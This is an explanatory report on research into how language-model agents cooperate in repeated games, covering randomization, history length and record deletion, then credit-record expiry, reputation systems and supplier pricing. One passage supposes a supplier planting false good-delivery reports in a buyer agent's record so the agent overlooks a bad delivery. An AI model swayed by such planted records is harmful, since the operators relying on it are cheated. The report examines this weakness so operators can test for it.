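Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested both abilities in six models. One test used matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ. Any predictable habit gives the opponent an advantage. In this version, one player won a larger prize for matching on a particular option. The equilibrium still requires that player to choose the option half the time, but when the prize was largest, the models chose it in at least 95 per cent of their answers. In a sample of their written reasoning, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 worked out the correct probabilities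 every time and then simply picked one option.

Foster next gave the models a tool that returned a random number. To measure how predictable they still were, Foster fitted an opponent to half of each model's answers and tested it on the other half. Against Qwen3.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the opponent earned about 4 to 14 per cent more than its equilibrium payoff. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, its gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

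Much of the difference came from how often the models used the tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in nearly every decision, and the average gap between its choice rates and the equilibrium fell from 17.3 to 2.2 percentage points. Gemma 4 used it in only 7 per cent of decisions when the prizes were unequal, and its average gap rose from 18.5 to 19.1 points.

The second test is closer to what generous tit-for-tat requires, because the prompt stated the probability and the model only had to choose with that probability. The table shows how often each model chose the named option when it reasoned before answering.

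| Model | Told 10%, no tool | Told 10%, tool | Told 33%, no tool | Told 33%, tool | Told 50%, no tool | Told 50%, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 12% | 3% | 37% | 84% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 8% | 0% | 38% | 51% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 10% | 0% | 31% | 70% | 49% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0% | 9% | 0% | 37% | 77% | 50% |
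| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 2% | 11% | 4% | 32% | 90% | 47% |

Without the tool, the models almost always chose the more likely option. If they did the same in repeated dealings, an agent told to forgive a third of defections would forgive almost none, so it would in effect play tit-for-tat and get stuck in cycles of retaliation. Based on GPT-6 Luna's figure, an agent told to forgive half of defections might forgive 84 per cent, and a partner that cheated it every other week would then average about 3.8 points.

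Showing the models their own past choices did not make their later choices random. When the stated probability was a third, Gemma 4 chose the named option exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences of ten decisions. Chance would produce about 12 such sequences. At 50 per cent, five of the six models switched options between consecutive decisions at least 80 per cent of the time. A partner that noticed such a pattern could often predict whether the agent would forgive its next defection.

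With the tool, all six models came close to the stated probabilities, and most of the gaps are no larger than chance would produce. But a forgiveness rate of one third is already the safe limit, so a small overshoot would make the agent exploitable. A lower target, such as 10 per cent, is safer.

Foster did not test forgiveness, and the stated-probability task had no opponent or prizes. In matching pennies, which had both, several models often ignored the tool when one option looked better. Retaliation may likewise look better to a model whose partner has just defected. An operator can avoid the problem by having the program that runs the agent draw the number and decide whether to forgive.

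## What long histories do to language models

A purchasing agent that trades every day accumulates 80 rounds of history in less than three months, but most experiments with language models last ten rounds or fewer. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran matches of up to 500 rounds and varied how much of the history the models could see. Showing them more usually reduced cooperation, sometimes to almost nothing.

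### From no record to 80 rounds

The researchers tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In each match, two or three copies of the same model played one of four games. The prompt listed everyone's moves and the agent's own points for the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers also told the models that another round would follow with a probability of 99 per cent and that the goal was the highest total in the long run. The models had to write out their reasoning before each move. The researchers ran every combination three times.

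In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's payoff was 300 for defecting against a cooperator, 200 if both cooperated, 100 if both defected and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The other games were versions of the public-goods game, traveller's dilemma and trust game that Tewolde and colleagues used. The table shows how often each model cooperated with a record of two rounds and with a record of 80.

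| Model | Prisoner's dilemma (%) | Public goods (%) | Traveller's dilemma (%) | Trust game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
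| Mistral 7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Liu and colleagues class 18 of the 28 combinations as declining and 10 as stable, meaning that cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more at every length. The division is rough, because it leaves out records of zero and one round and counts Qwen as stable in the trust game, even though its cooperation fell to 90 per cent there with ten rounds. The declines also range from 3 percentage points, for Mistral in the trust game, to 85 points, for GPT-OSS-120B in the same game.

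GPT-OSS-20B was the only model whose cooperation collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperated in 92 per cent of moves with a record of two rounds, 36 per cent with five and 12 per cent with 40. With 80 rounds it cooperated in 21 per cent, though this varied widely between runs. The model's average payoff fell from 189 points a round with two rounds on record to 114 with 80, only slightly above the 100 points from constant mutual defection. Mistral's cooperation declined slightly, and the other five models almost always cooperated when they had any record.

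A larger model was not necessarily safer. GPT-OSS-120B is the largest of the seven by total size, yet its cooperation fell to 13 per cent or less in three of the games. No model was stable in all four games. Llama 3.3 kept cooperating in three but almost stopped in the trust game.

The percentages exaggerate some of the losses. In the traveller's dilemma, players claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points, and only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. Qwen's cooperation fell from 89 to 8 per cent, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97 points, so its copies had mostly moved down one step to claiming 4. GPT-OSS-20B's average payoff fell to 2.17, close to the lowest possible claim.

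In 17 of the 18 combinations where cooperation declined, it peaked with a record of five rounds or fewer, and in nine of them with a single round. But a one-round record is risky. In the public-goods game, Gemma never contributed when shown one round, but contributed 74 per cent of the time when shown two. Having no record was usually even worse. In the trust game, no model cooperated more than 15 per cent of the time without one.

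### How a long record stops cooperation from resuming

Liu and colleagues suggest that a stray defection provokes retaliation, which then stays in the prompt and makes further defection more likely. An agent that punishes every defection still on record gets stuck in the same way, as calculated earlier. Liu and colleagues also compare the pattern to the Beijing experiment, in which people cooperated less when they saw four past meetings than when they saw two.

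The models' written reasoning fits this account. In the trust game, with two rounds on record, Gemma responded to a run of defections by cooperating to see whether its partner would follow. With 80 rounds on record, it noted that its partner always defected, and it settled for the 4 points a round from mutual defection. In the public-goods game, GPT-OSS-20B with a 20-round record planned to contribute only after both other players had done so together. If three copies all follow this rule, they will never start contributing again once they have stopped.

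Whether cooperation collapsed in a match could depend on chance. With 40 rounds on record, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34 per cent cooperation in the traveller's dilemma, and the standard deviation was 47 points. Three runs would produce these figures if one stayed fully cooperative and cooperation collapsed almost completely in the other two. With so few runs, the averages are a poor guide to any particular match.

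Liu and colleagues did not add mistakes at a controlled rate. The models made their first defections themselves, so a model that never defected never had to forgive. The five models with nearly perfect scores in the prisoner's dilemma had almost no defections in their records, however long the records were, so we can't infer from their scores whether they would recover from one. Qwen's record in the public-goods game is better evidence of tolerance. It contributed about 98 per cent of the time, so an 80-round record of three players contained about five defections on average, and cooperation continued.

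Pairing identical models may also exaggerate both outcomes. If a model tends to answer defection with defection, its copy does too, so neither is likely to stop retaliating. A model that always cooperates never meets a partner that takes advantage of it.

### Length or content

A longer record lengthens the prompt, which might confuse a model, and also shows the model older defections. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues replaced the older rounds in an 80-round trust game record with invented rounds in which both sides had cooperated, and left the most recent rounds unchanged. The table shows how often five models then cooperated.

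| What the record contained | Gemma 3 | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Scout | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 invented rounds, 2 real | 84% | 36% | 97% | 88% | 45% |
| 70 invented, 10 real | 46% | 26% | 66% | 71% | 33% |
| 60 invented, 20 real | 25% | 18% | 54% | 46% | 30% |
| 40 invented, 40 real | 11% | 13% | 32% | 12% | 29% |
| 80 real rounds | 10% | 3% | 7% | 2% | 35% |
| 2 real rounds only | 51% | 29% | 51% | 45% | 38% |

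Models can cooperate when given a long prompt, since Llama 3.3's cooperation rose from 7 to 97 per cent with no change in the number of rounds shown. All five models also cooperated more when shown 78 invented rounds and two real ones than when shown the two real rounds alone. However, the invented rounds gave the models a long, very favourable record of their partner, which may have outweighed any harm from the extra length. A test of length alone would need older rounds that contain no information about the partner's behaviour.

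A second test in the traveller's dilemma comes closer to isolating the effect of content, because both versions of the history had the same length, with 78 invented rounds and two real ones. The invented rounds were either all full cooperation or a mix of full cooperation and full defection, in proportions based on the models' real play. Content made a large difference for two models. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42 per cent of the time with the fully cooperative history and 3 per cent with the mixed one, and Mistral's rate fell from 52 to 29 per cent. Gemma's fell from 99 to 94 per cent, and both Llama models cooperated in nearly every round with either history.

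A cheat could exploit the same sensitivity. If a supplier inserted dozens of false reports of good deliveries into a buyer's record, the buyer's agent might overlook a recent bad delivery. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because both players in their matches were ordinary copies of the model.

### Cooperation without written reasoning

The researchers also repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked only for the move, with no written reasoning. With an 80-round record, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, the same in seven and lower in four. The next table shows, for each model, the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most.

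| Model | Game | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Trust game | 100% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Traveller's dilemma | 85% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Traveller's dilemma | 100% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | Public goods | 100% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | Public goods | 70% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Trust game | 21% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Public goods | 9% | 4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the damage worse, because a model that has to explain its move uses more words to list past defections. But their conclusion reflects the most extreme cases. In the public-goods game, Gemma contributed 53 per cent of the time with reasoning and never without it.

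Higher cooperation without reasoning may also mean that a model is responding less to what its partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma, all seven models cooperated at least 87 per cent of the time without reasoning, even when they had no record of their partner's moves. They couldn't have been rewarding good behaviour they couldn't see, so this looks more like a habit of cooperating. The habit works well between copies of a model but would do badly against a partner that cheats, which the experiment did not include.

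Cooperation still collapsed in both GPT-OSS models when they were asked to give only their move. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 97 per cent with two rounds to 25 per cent with 80. GPT-OSS-120B's rate fell from 91 to 2 per cent in the trust game. OpenAI trained these models to reason before they answer, so they may have reasoned even when asked not to explain.

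The results for three-round records are odd. Without reasoning, Gemma contributed 79 per cent of the time in the public-goods game when it saw three rounds, but never when it saw two or five. Llama 3.3 cooperated 61 per cent of the time in the trust game at three rounds, but every time at two and five. Both three-round figures are close to the ones with reasoning, so these runs may have used the reasoning prompt by mistake. The comparison at 80 rounds doesn't depend on them.

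### A short record against a long one

If an operator shortens only its own agent's record, the agent will meet partners that still remember everything. Liu and colleagues tested this by pairing two copies of the same model, one that saw two rounds of history and one that saw 80. In the trust game, the copy with the shorter record cooperated more for all five models tested.

| Model | Both see 2 rounds | Both see 80 rounds | Mixed pair, 2-round agent | Mixed pair, 80-round agent |
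|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51% | 10% | 38% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 22% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 6% | 32% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 45% | 2% | 32% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 35% | 41% | 31% |

The short-record agent kept cooperating, though its partner seldom reciprocated. With Llama 4 Scout, it cooperated almost eight times as often as its partner. Part of this gap may come from the difference between the players' roles, because the paper describes the trust game as having different payoffs for each role and reports results only with the short-record agent as player 1.

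The public-goods game avoids this problem because all three players have the same role. Each starts a round with 1 point and can keep or contribute it. A contribution grows to 1.5 points, which the three players share equally, so a contributor gives up 1 point and gets half a point back.

When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a two-round record played two with 80-round records, it contributed 38 per cent of the time and they contributed 5 per cent. At these rates, the short-record agent would earn about 0.86 points a round, less than the 1 point it could guarantee itself by never contributing. The long-record agents would earn about 1.19 each, which is more than their partner but less than the 1.24 or so that each agent would earn if all three had short records. Schmid and colleagues found a similar conflict in their simulations, although there the player with fewer options came out ahead.

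Liu and colleagues' claim that distrust is contagious, with even one long-record agent lowering a group's contributions, holds for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral but not for Llama 4 Scout. Its groups contributed more with one or two long-record agents (89 and 90 per cent) than with none (83 per cent), and their rate was low only with three (46 per cent). Results also varied considerably between runs. A group of three GPT-OSS-20B agents with 80-round records contributed 5 per cent of the time in the main experiment and 21 per cent in this one.

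### Whether looking ahead prevents the collapse

To find out why some combinations stayed cooperative, Liu and colleagues searched 378,000 pieces of written reasoning for words from two lists. One list contained forward-looking terms such as "future", "long-term", "signal" and "forgive", and the other contained terms about risk and past behaviour, such as "betray", "punish", "pattern" and "consistently". With an 80-round record, forward-looking terms made up 50 per cent of the matches in stable combinations and 34 per cent in the others.

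A separate analysis counted words from lists of cooperative and defensive terms. As the history grew from two rounds to 80, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperative words fell from 36 to 15 per thousand, while its defensive words went from 14 to 13. Liu and colleagues infer that the models lose the intention to cooperate rather than become more suspicious.

Word counts are weak evidence of intention. A player in a cooperative match has more reason to write about continuing to cooperate, so the words may result from the cooperation instead of causing it. The word lists also misclassify some arguments. Llama 4 Scout justified cooperating in the traveller's dilemma by noting that both players had "consistently" made the highest claim, and that word is counted as a sign of following the past. The prompt also mentions "future rounds" and a "long-term objective", so a model could score as forward-looking by repeating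 its instructions.

The researchers therefore tried to change the reasoning directly. They collected reasoning from public-goods games played by six models and had Llama 3.3 rate 12,000 samples for forward-looking reasoning, coherence and specific use of the history. After further filtering, they trained Mistral 7B on 1,751 of the samples with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The next table shows the result with an 80-round record.

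| Game | Mistral 7B before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Public goods | 50% | 100% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 17% | 96% |
| Trust game | 35% | 100% |

The training examples came only from the public-goods game, so the model can't have improved in the other three games by memorising the right moves for them. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming hardly changed. The trained model was less reliable in the traveller's dilemma at some record lengths, where 12 to 25 per cent of runs still ended in mutual undercutting.

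But the experiment doesn't establish that looking ahead caused the improvement. The researchers selected samples for their style of reasoning, regardless of the final move, but 98 per cent of the selected samples ended in cooperation. Mistral may have learned just to cooperate and to give reasons for it. Training another copy on equally cooperative examples with little forward-looking reasoning would help distinguish these explanations. Testing the trained model against a partner that defects would be just as informative, because it would show whether the model still responds to defections.

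### A hundred agents that can move away

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, found a steep decline with far shorter records. They placed 100 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash in a simulated two-dimensional space. In each of 500 steps, every agent chose whether to cooperate and where to move, and played a prisoner's dilemma with all agents within a certain distance. An agent scored 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection and −2 for cooperating with a defector, and closer neighbours counted for more. Each agent also had scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism.

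The prompt listed up to three past meetings with each neighbour, including both moves and the agent's own payoff. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| Past meetings shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 90% | 26% | 14% | 8% |
| Average number of neighbours | 17.6 | 3.75 | 2.65 | 2.48 |

When the prompt included no past meetings, the agents gathered in large cooperative groups. When it included one, groups repeatedly formed and broke up. When it included three, the agents scattered until they had fewer than the three or so neighbours they would have if placed at random. Scattering makes sense with these payoffs, because two agents that both defect lose 1 point each, while an agent on its own loses nothing.

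The agents on the plane always saw whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, even when the prompt included no past meetings. They could respond to that move in the next step, much as tit-for-tat does. Their zero-memory condition is therefore closer to a one-round record in Liu and colleagues' experiment than to no record. Liu and colleagues' models mostly defected with no record, but cooperation was often at its highest with a record of one round. Cooperation on the plane dropped after the first added meeting, much as Llama 3.3's cooperation in Liu and colleagues' trust game fell from 100 to 51 per cent when its record grew from one round to two.

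The rules of the simulation probably made the decline steeper. An agent had to make the same move towards all its neighbours, so if it defected to punish one, it also defected on the rest, an effect called crosstalk. Each additional recorded meeting gave an agent another possible reason to defect on everyone nearby. A purchasing agent that can treat each supplier separately doesn't have this problem.

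Cooperation also varied with the agents' assigned personalities. When agents saw one past meeting, those with higher agreeableness scores cooperated more (a correlation of 0.55), and those with higher neuroticism scores cooperated less (−0.23). In the paper's example, an agent with a high neuroticism score says it is anxious about being exploited and switches to defection. A prompt that describes an agent as anxious gives it a reason to dwell on the bad entries in its record.

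Hishiki and colleagues also used a program to score the sentences in which agents referred to the past, from −1 for negative to +1 for positive. The average score fell from about 0.85 when agents were shown no past meetings to −0.45 when they were shown three. Agents surrounded by defectors have more defection to describe, so the researchers repeated the analysis for the first 30 steps, before cooperation had settled at its final level. The score fell less, from about 0.4 to −0.1. This supports the idea that the model interprets longer records more negatively, but defection could already have spread within 30 steps, and the scoring program was trained on film reviews, so it may misjudge the agents' sentences.

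The same experiment with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, gave the opposite result. Its agents cooperated 28 per cent of the time when shown no past meetings and 77 per cent when shown three, and their sentences about the past became less negative. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that differences in training may lead two models to interpret the same record in opposite ways. But the models also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment can't show which difference is responsible.

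### Deleting the log but keeping the notes

If old defections in the prompt cause the damage, deleting them should help. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played 20 rounds against a program that always defected. From round 14, the researchers removed the program's defections from the record, cut the record to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged.

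Cooperation did not recover under any of these rules. It fell by 5.1 percentage points after the researchers removed the defections and by 5.4 points when they changed nothing. It fell by 4.4 points with a three-round record and by 7.0 points with a seven-round one. Differences of this size may be chance, because cooperation also fell by 0.7 to 6.0 points among agents that had never seen any history and so had nothing to delete.

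In half of the runs, the agents wrote reflections on the game, which stayed in later prompts. When the researchers removed the defections, agents with reflections cooperated 9.3 points less afterwards, compared with 0.8 points less for agents without them. Monoli and colleagues argue that the agents were still following their own earlier conclusions, such as that the opponent was hostile. The comparison fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. If it is right, deleting the records of a partner's bad deliveries would do little to change an agent's behavior if the operator keeps the agent's note calling the partner untrustworthy.

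The choice of opponent severely limits the experiment. Against a program that always defects, cooperating earns 0 points and defecting earns 1, so an agent that failed to "recover" was playing correctly. The program also kept defecting after round 14, so agents with a shortened record saw new defections almost at once. A better test would use a partner that had defected in the past and then started cooperating.

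### Evidence from stronger models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Liu and colleagues' experiment with the strongest current models. The seven models in that experiment are all well behind the strongest ones, as is Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Studies of newer models only partly answer the question. Tewolde and colleagues found no consistent effect of record length when partners stayed the same, but they compared only records of two, three and four rounds, in matches that lasted five rounds on average. Affonso showed models the full history, but the prisoner's dilemma matches ended after ten rounds.

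Affonso's results suggest caution in applying findings from small models to large ones. Anthropic's two Haiku models, the smallest and cheapest of its models in the study, cooperated 39 and 40 per cent of the time, compared with 69 to 72 per cent for its four larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 Mini 6 per cent. A stronger model might tolerate old defections better, or it might reason about them at greater length and retaliate more.

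An operator can test its agent without running hundreds of rounds by writing several records that end with the same few rounds and differ only in what came before. Comparing two 80-round records, one clean and one with ten old defections, measures the effect of content. Comparing clean records of 10 and 80 rounds shows how the agent responds to a longer history of good behaviour. Moving a single defection from last week to a year ago would show whether its age affects the agent's response.

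## What markets show about keeping and erasing records

A retention rule that suits two trading partners can harm others. Lenders who keep every default on file protect themselves, but together they may shut out borrowers who have since become reliable. Sellers who remember each other's prices can use tit-for-tat to keep prices high for their customers.

### When a credit file drops a bankruptcy

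Credit bureaus collect people's borrowing histories and sell them to lenders. Under section 605 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, US bureaus must stop reporting a bankruptcy ten years after the court's order, and most other bad entries after seven. These limits don't apply to criminal convictions, or to reports for loans of $150,000 or more or for jobs that pay $75,000 or more. *Community Enforcement of Trust* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2018) cites a count of 113 countries with credit bureaus, of which 90 per cent limit how long bad entries last.

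In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, Musto (2004) studied what happened to borrowers when a bankruptcy disappeared from their credit files. The main database, from the credit bureau Experian, followed 44,353 people who had gone through Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which cancels most debts. The law sets the removal date years in advance, so a jump in someone's credit score at that point is unlikely to reflect a change in their circumstances. Musto compared people in their tenth year after bankruptcy with others whose entries were not due for removal. The table shows how far removal moved people up the credit score ranking, beyond the usual change for the year.

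| Percentile before removal | 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra rise, in percentile points | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 19.3 |

People with otherwise good files gained most, because the bankruptcy was the main thing holding them back. Lenders responded within months. Among former bankrupts with higher scores, credit-card limits rose by about $1,800 more than usual in the tenth year, while those with low scores gained almost nothing.

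The improvement did not last. In a smaller database with monthly reports, 96 people gained about 10 points on their credit scores when the entry was removed, but 18 months later their scores were about 10 points below what their original scores predicted. In the main database, people who had lost the entry owed about $8,200 more by September 1997 than their earlier debts and scores predicted, and they were more likely to be at least 30 days late on a payment. Musto concludes that removal led to excessive lending. The long-run evidence for this is weaker than the short-run evidence because it compares people who had gone bankrupt with people who had no bankruptcy on file, so some of the later trouble may reflect lasting differences between the two groups.

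A full accounting would also include what borrowers gain outside the credit market. Bos and Liberman studied a Swedish policy change that altered how long past defaults stayed public. People whose defaults disappeared earlier were more likely to have a job and earned more. In the United States, credit limits and borrowing rose after bankruptcy records were removed, but tax records show no effect on employment or earnings.

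The American rule requires credit bureaus to delete old bankruptcy records but doesn't cover lenders' own files. Musto notes that a card company could apparently still reject someone over a 12-year-old bankruptcy that involved one of its own cards. Agents that exchange reports about suppliers could make the same distinction, deleting old shared reports while each agent keeps its own records of past dealings.

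### Forgetting as an incentive

Erasing a default from a borrower's record reduces the penalty for defaulting, which should encourage more defaults. Elul and Gottardi (2014) argue in *Bankruptcy* that erasure can also restore a borrower's reason to behave well. In their model, entrepreneurs need a new loan for each of a series of risky projects and can reduce the risk of failure by making an effort.

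A simplified example shows the two effects. Suppose careful management lowers an entrepreneur's payoff by 3 points and is enough to avoid a default. With a default on file, the entrepreneur pays such high interest that staying in business is worth only 2 points, so being careful isn't worthwhile. If the default is erased, lenders can no longer tell this entrepreneur from safer ones and charge everyone the same rate. Staying in business is then worth 6 points, and being careful is worthwhile. But an entrepreneur who has never defaulted also knows that a default would eventually be erased. If defaulting therefore means losing 4 points instead of 6, being careful is still worthwhile. If it means losing only 2, being careful is no longer worthwhile, and erasing defaults leads to the carelessness it was meant to prevent.

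An earlier version of *Bankruptcy* describes the same trade-off, in which forgetting weakens incentives before a default and usually strengthens them afterwards. Some forgetting is best when borrowers are patient and already have strong incentives, their average quality isn't too low, and poor effort does limited damage.

Elul and Gottardi also show that forgetting has to come from regulation, because lenders would not forget voluntarily. If every other lender ignored old defaults, a lender that still checked them could leave the riskier borrowers to its competitors.

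### How long to keep good and bad reports

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, reach a different conclusion about which entries to erase. In their model, each seller is either good or bad and switches between the two at random, as a firm might when it gets new managers. Sellers do not choose how hard to try. Each buyer meets a seller only once, pays what the product seems to be worth, and then leaves a good or bad report for later buyers.

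Suppose a product costs a seller 1 point to supply and is worth 2 points to a buyer if the seller is good and nothing if the seller is bad. Each seller gets a chance to sell about once a month. About once a year, a seller's quality resets, with a 0.4 probability of being good. If buyers know nothing about a seller, the product is worth 0.8 points to them on average, which is less than it costs to supply, so nobody trades without reports.

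Permanent reports eventually stop trade too, even if buyers start out knowing which sellers are good. Sooner or later every good seller turns bad, makes a sale and receives a bad report. After that, the probability buyers assign to the seller being good climbs back towards 0.4 but never exceeds it. That is too low for anyone to buy, so the seller can never earn a new report. One by one, all the sellers drop out.

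Trade can continue if bad reports expire. Suppose a site shows bad reports for T years and doesn't show good ones at all. A seller whose bad report has just expired is good with probability z = 0.4(1 − e⁻ᵀ). The remaining steps give the quality of the sellers with no report showing:

1. Let G be the number of good sellers in this group and B the number of bad ones.
2. Each year 0.6G good sellers turn bad, and 0.4B bad ones turn good.
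3. Bad sellers make 12B sales a year. Each sale removes one bad seller from the group for T years. In a steady market, a seller whose report has expired takes the vacant place, and this seller is good with probability z.
4. The number of good sellers stays constant if 0.6G = (0.4 + 12z)B, so the good share of the group is (0.4 + 12z)/(1 + 12z).

Buyers need this share to be at least half, so the site must keep bad reports for at least 16 days. The table shows the effect of keeping them longer. The last row is the value of the products sold minus their cost, averaged over all sellers, including those who can't trade.

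| Bad reports last | 1 month | 3 months | 7.5 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good sellers among those with no report showing | 57% | 71% | 81% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| Sellers able to trade | 70% | 53% | 42% | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| Net gain per seller per month | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The gain is greatest when reports last about 7.5 months, which matches the paper's formula for the best policy. Buyers get better products when reports last longer, but more sellers who have become good again remain shut out. At 7.5 months, a returning seller has only a 19 per cent chance of being good, so the first buyer to try that seller will probably lose. The market still benefits, because the sale produces a report that later buyers can use.

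Good reports need to expire much sooner than bad ones. If the site displays them, good sellers leave the group with no reports, which lowers the average quality of those who remain. When bad reports last 7.5 months, buyers stop trusting sellers with no reports if good reports last more than about 52 days. The limit is this short because a seller with a good report keeps selling and earning new ones, and may stay out of the unrated group for years, while a seller with a bad report sells nothing and returns to the group as soon as the report expires.

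Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo note that Elul and Gottardi recommend the opposite, which is to forget defaults and remember successful repayments forever. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, that policy would close the market when average quality is low. Both recommendations can be right, because forgetting defaults makes sense when the main problem is that borrowers have stopped trying, while forgetting good reports makes sense when buyers won't try unrated sellers. The results of *Memory and Markets* also hold when sellers plan ahead and can invest in quality, but for a narrower range of policies.

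The case for letting records expire is weaker for a buyer that deals with the same seller repeatedly, because the buyer itself benefits from what it learns. In the example, a buyer that pays 1 point to test an unknown seller loses 0.2 points on average. But if the seller turns out to be good, the buyer can expect about 20 more good deliveries before the seller turns bad, each worth 1 point more than it costs. A purchasing agent with its own long record would therefore retest old suppliers if it considered the value of future deliveries. An agent that judges every order separately would behave like the one-time buyers in the model and might never retest them.

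### Building a reputation and spending it

Sellers that know when a report will expire can plan around the date, just as a partner can wait for an agent's record to clear. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) show in *Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles* that this leads to cycles. In their model, buyers see only a seller's behavior in the last few periods and believe there is a small chance that the seller is always honest. An opportunistic seller that has recently cheated behaves well until the entry disappears. Once the record looks clean, buyers order more, which makes cheating more profitable, and the seller cheats again.

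Buyers who still see the old offence know that the seller is opportunistic. They also know that it wants a clean record, so they increasingly trust it as the offence's expiry date approaches. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble because these informed buyers help build a reputation that later buyers will pay for.

A longer record slows the cycle, but Kaya and Roy (2020), in *Market Screening with Limited Records*, find that it doesn't always increase the total gains from trade. A longer record lets buyers test sellers less often, but it also gives bad sellers more reason to imitate good ones, because each success stays on the record longer. Buyers then learn less from good behaviour.

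Another problem, according to Bhaskar and Thomas, is that people who read a record may have no reason to punish the misconduct it shows. In their model, each lender meets a borrower only once and cares only whether the current loan will be repaid.

Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 point to the borrower, and defaulting brings 2 points more than repaying. A default stays on record for three rounds, during which lenders are supposed to refuse the borrower loans. Borrowers value each later round at 0.9 times the one before. A borrower with a clean record who defaults would lose 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 points in future loans, which is more than the 2 points gained, so repaying is better. The next table shows what borrowers with a default on record would do if a lender broke the rule and gave them a loan.

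| Further rounds until the old default disappears | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of future loans lost by defaulting again | 2.44 | 1.54 | 0.73 |
| Gain from defaulting again | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Borrower's choice | Repay | Default | Default |

A borrower in the last round of punishment has as much to lose as one with a clean record, so lenders who can see the date of the default will lend to this borrower. This shortens the punishment to two rounds. A clean borrower would then lose only 1.71 points by defaulting, so clean borrowers default too, and lenders stop lending to anyone.

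Keeping the default on record for ten rounds would not help. Lenders would start lending to the defaulter in the tenth round, then in the ninth, and so on until the punishment was again too short to deter anyone. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that no fixed record length prevents this when lenders have exact information, if the equilibrium must also survive small changes in payoffs.

The remedy is to tell lenders only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last three rounds, so they can't pick out those who are about to regain a clean record. When accidental defaults happen at a steady rate, the three groups in the table are about equally large, so two in three marked borrowers would default again. If a lender gains 1 point from a repaid loan and loses 2 from a default, lending to a marked borrower loses 1 point on average. Lenders therefore refuse, and marked borrowers serve the full punishment.

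Earlier results favoured exact sequences over counts, but there the agent that read the record also had to choose a good response. Here, withholding the date stops readers from undermining a punishment that benefits everyone. When loans are very profitable, this simple scheme may need longer punishments to keep lenders from making exceptions, or may require them to lend to some marked borrowers at random. The risk of exceptions arises for a model that decides each case on its merits, but not for an agent whose program fixes both its retention rule and its response.

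### Sellers who remember each other's prices

Expiry rules can benefit outsiders by changing how two parties deal with each other. In collusion, the two parties' cooperation is what harms outsiders. Suppose two suppliers can each make a part for $8 and sell it to a factory for either $11 or $12. The factory buys 100 parts a week from the cheaper supplier, or 50 from each if their prices are equal. The table shows a supplier's weekly profit.

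| | Rival charges $12 | Rival charges $11 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier charges $12 | $200 | $0 |
| Supplier charges $11 | $300 | $150 |

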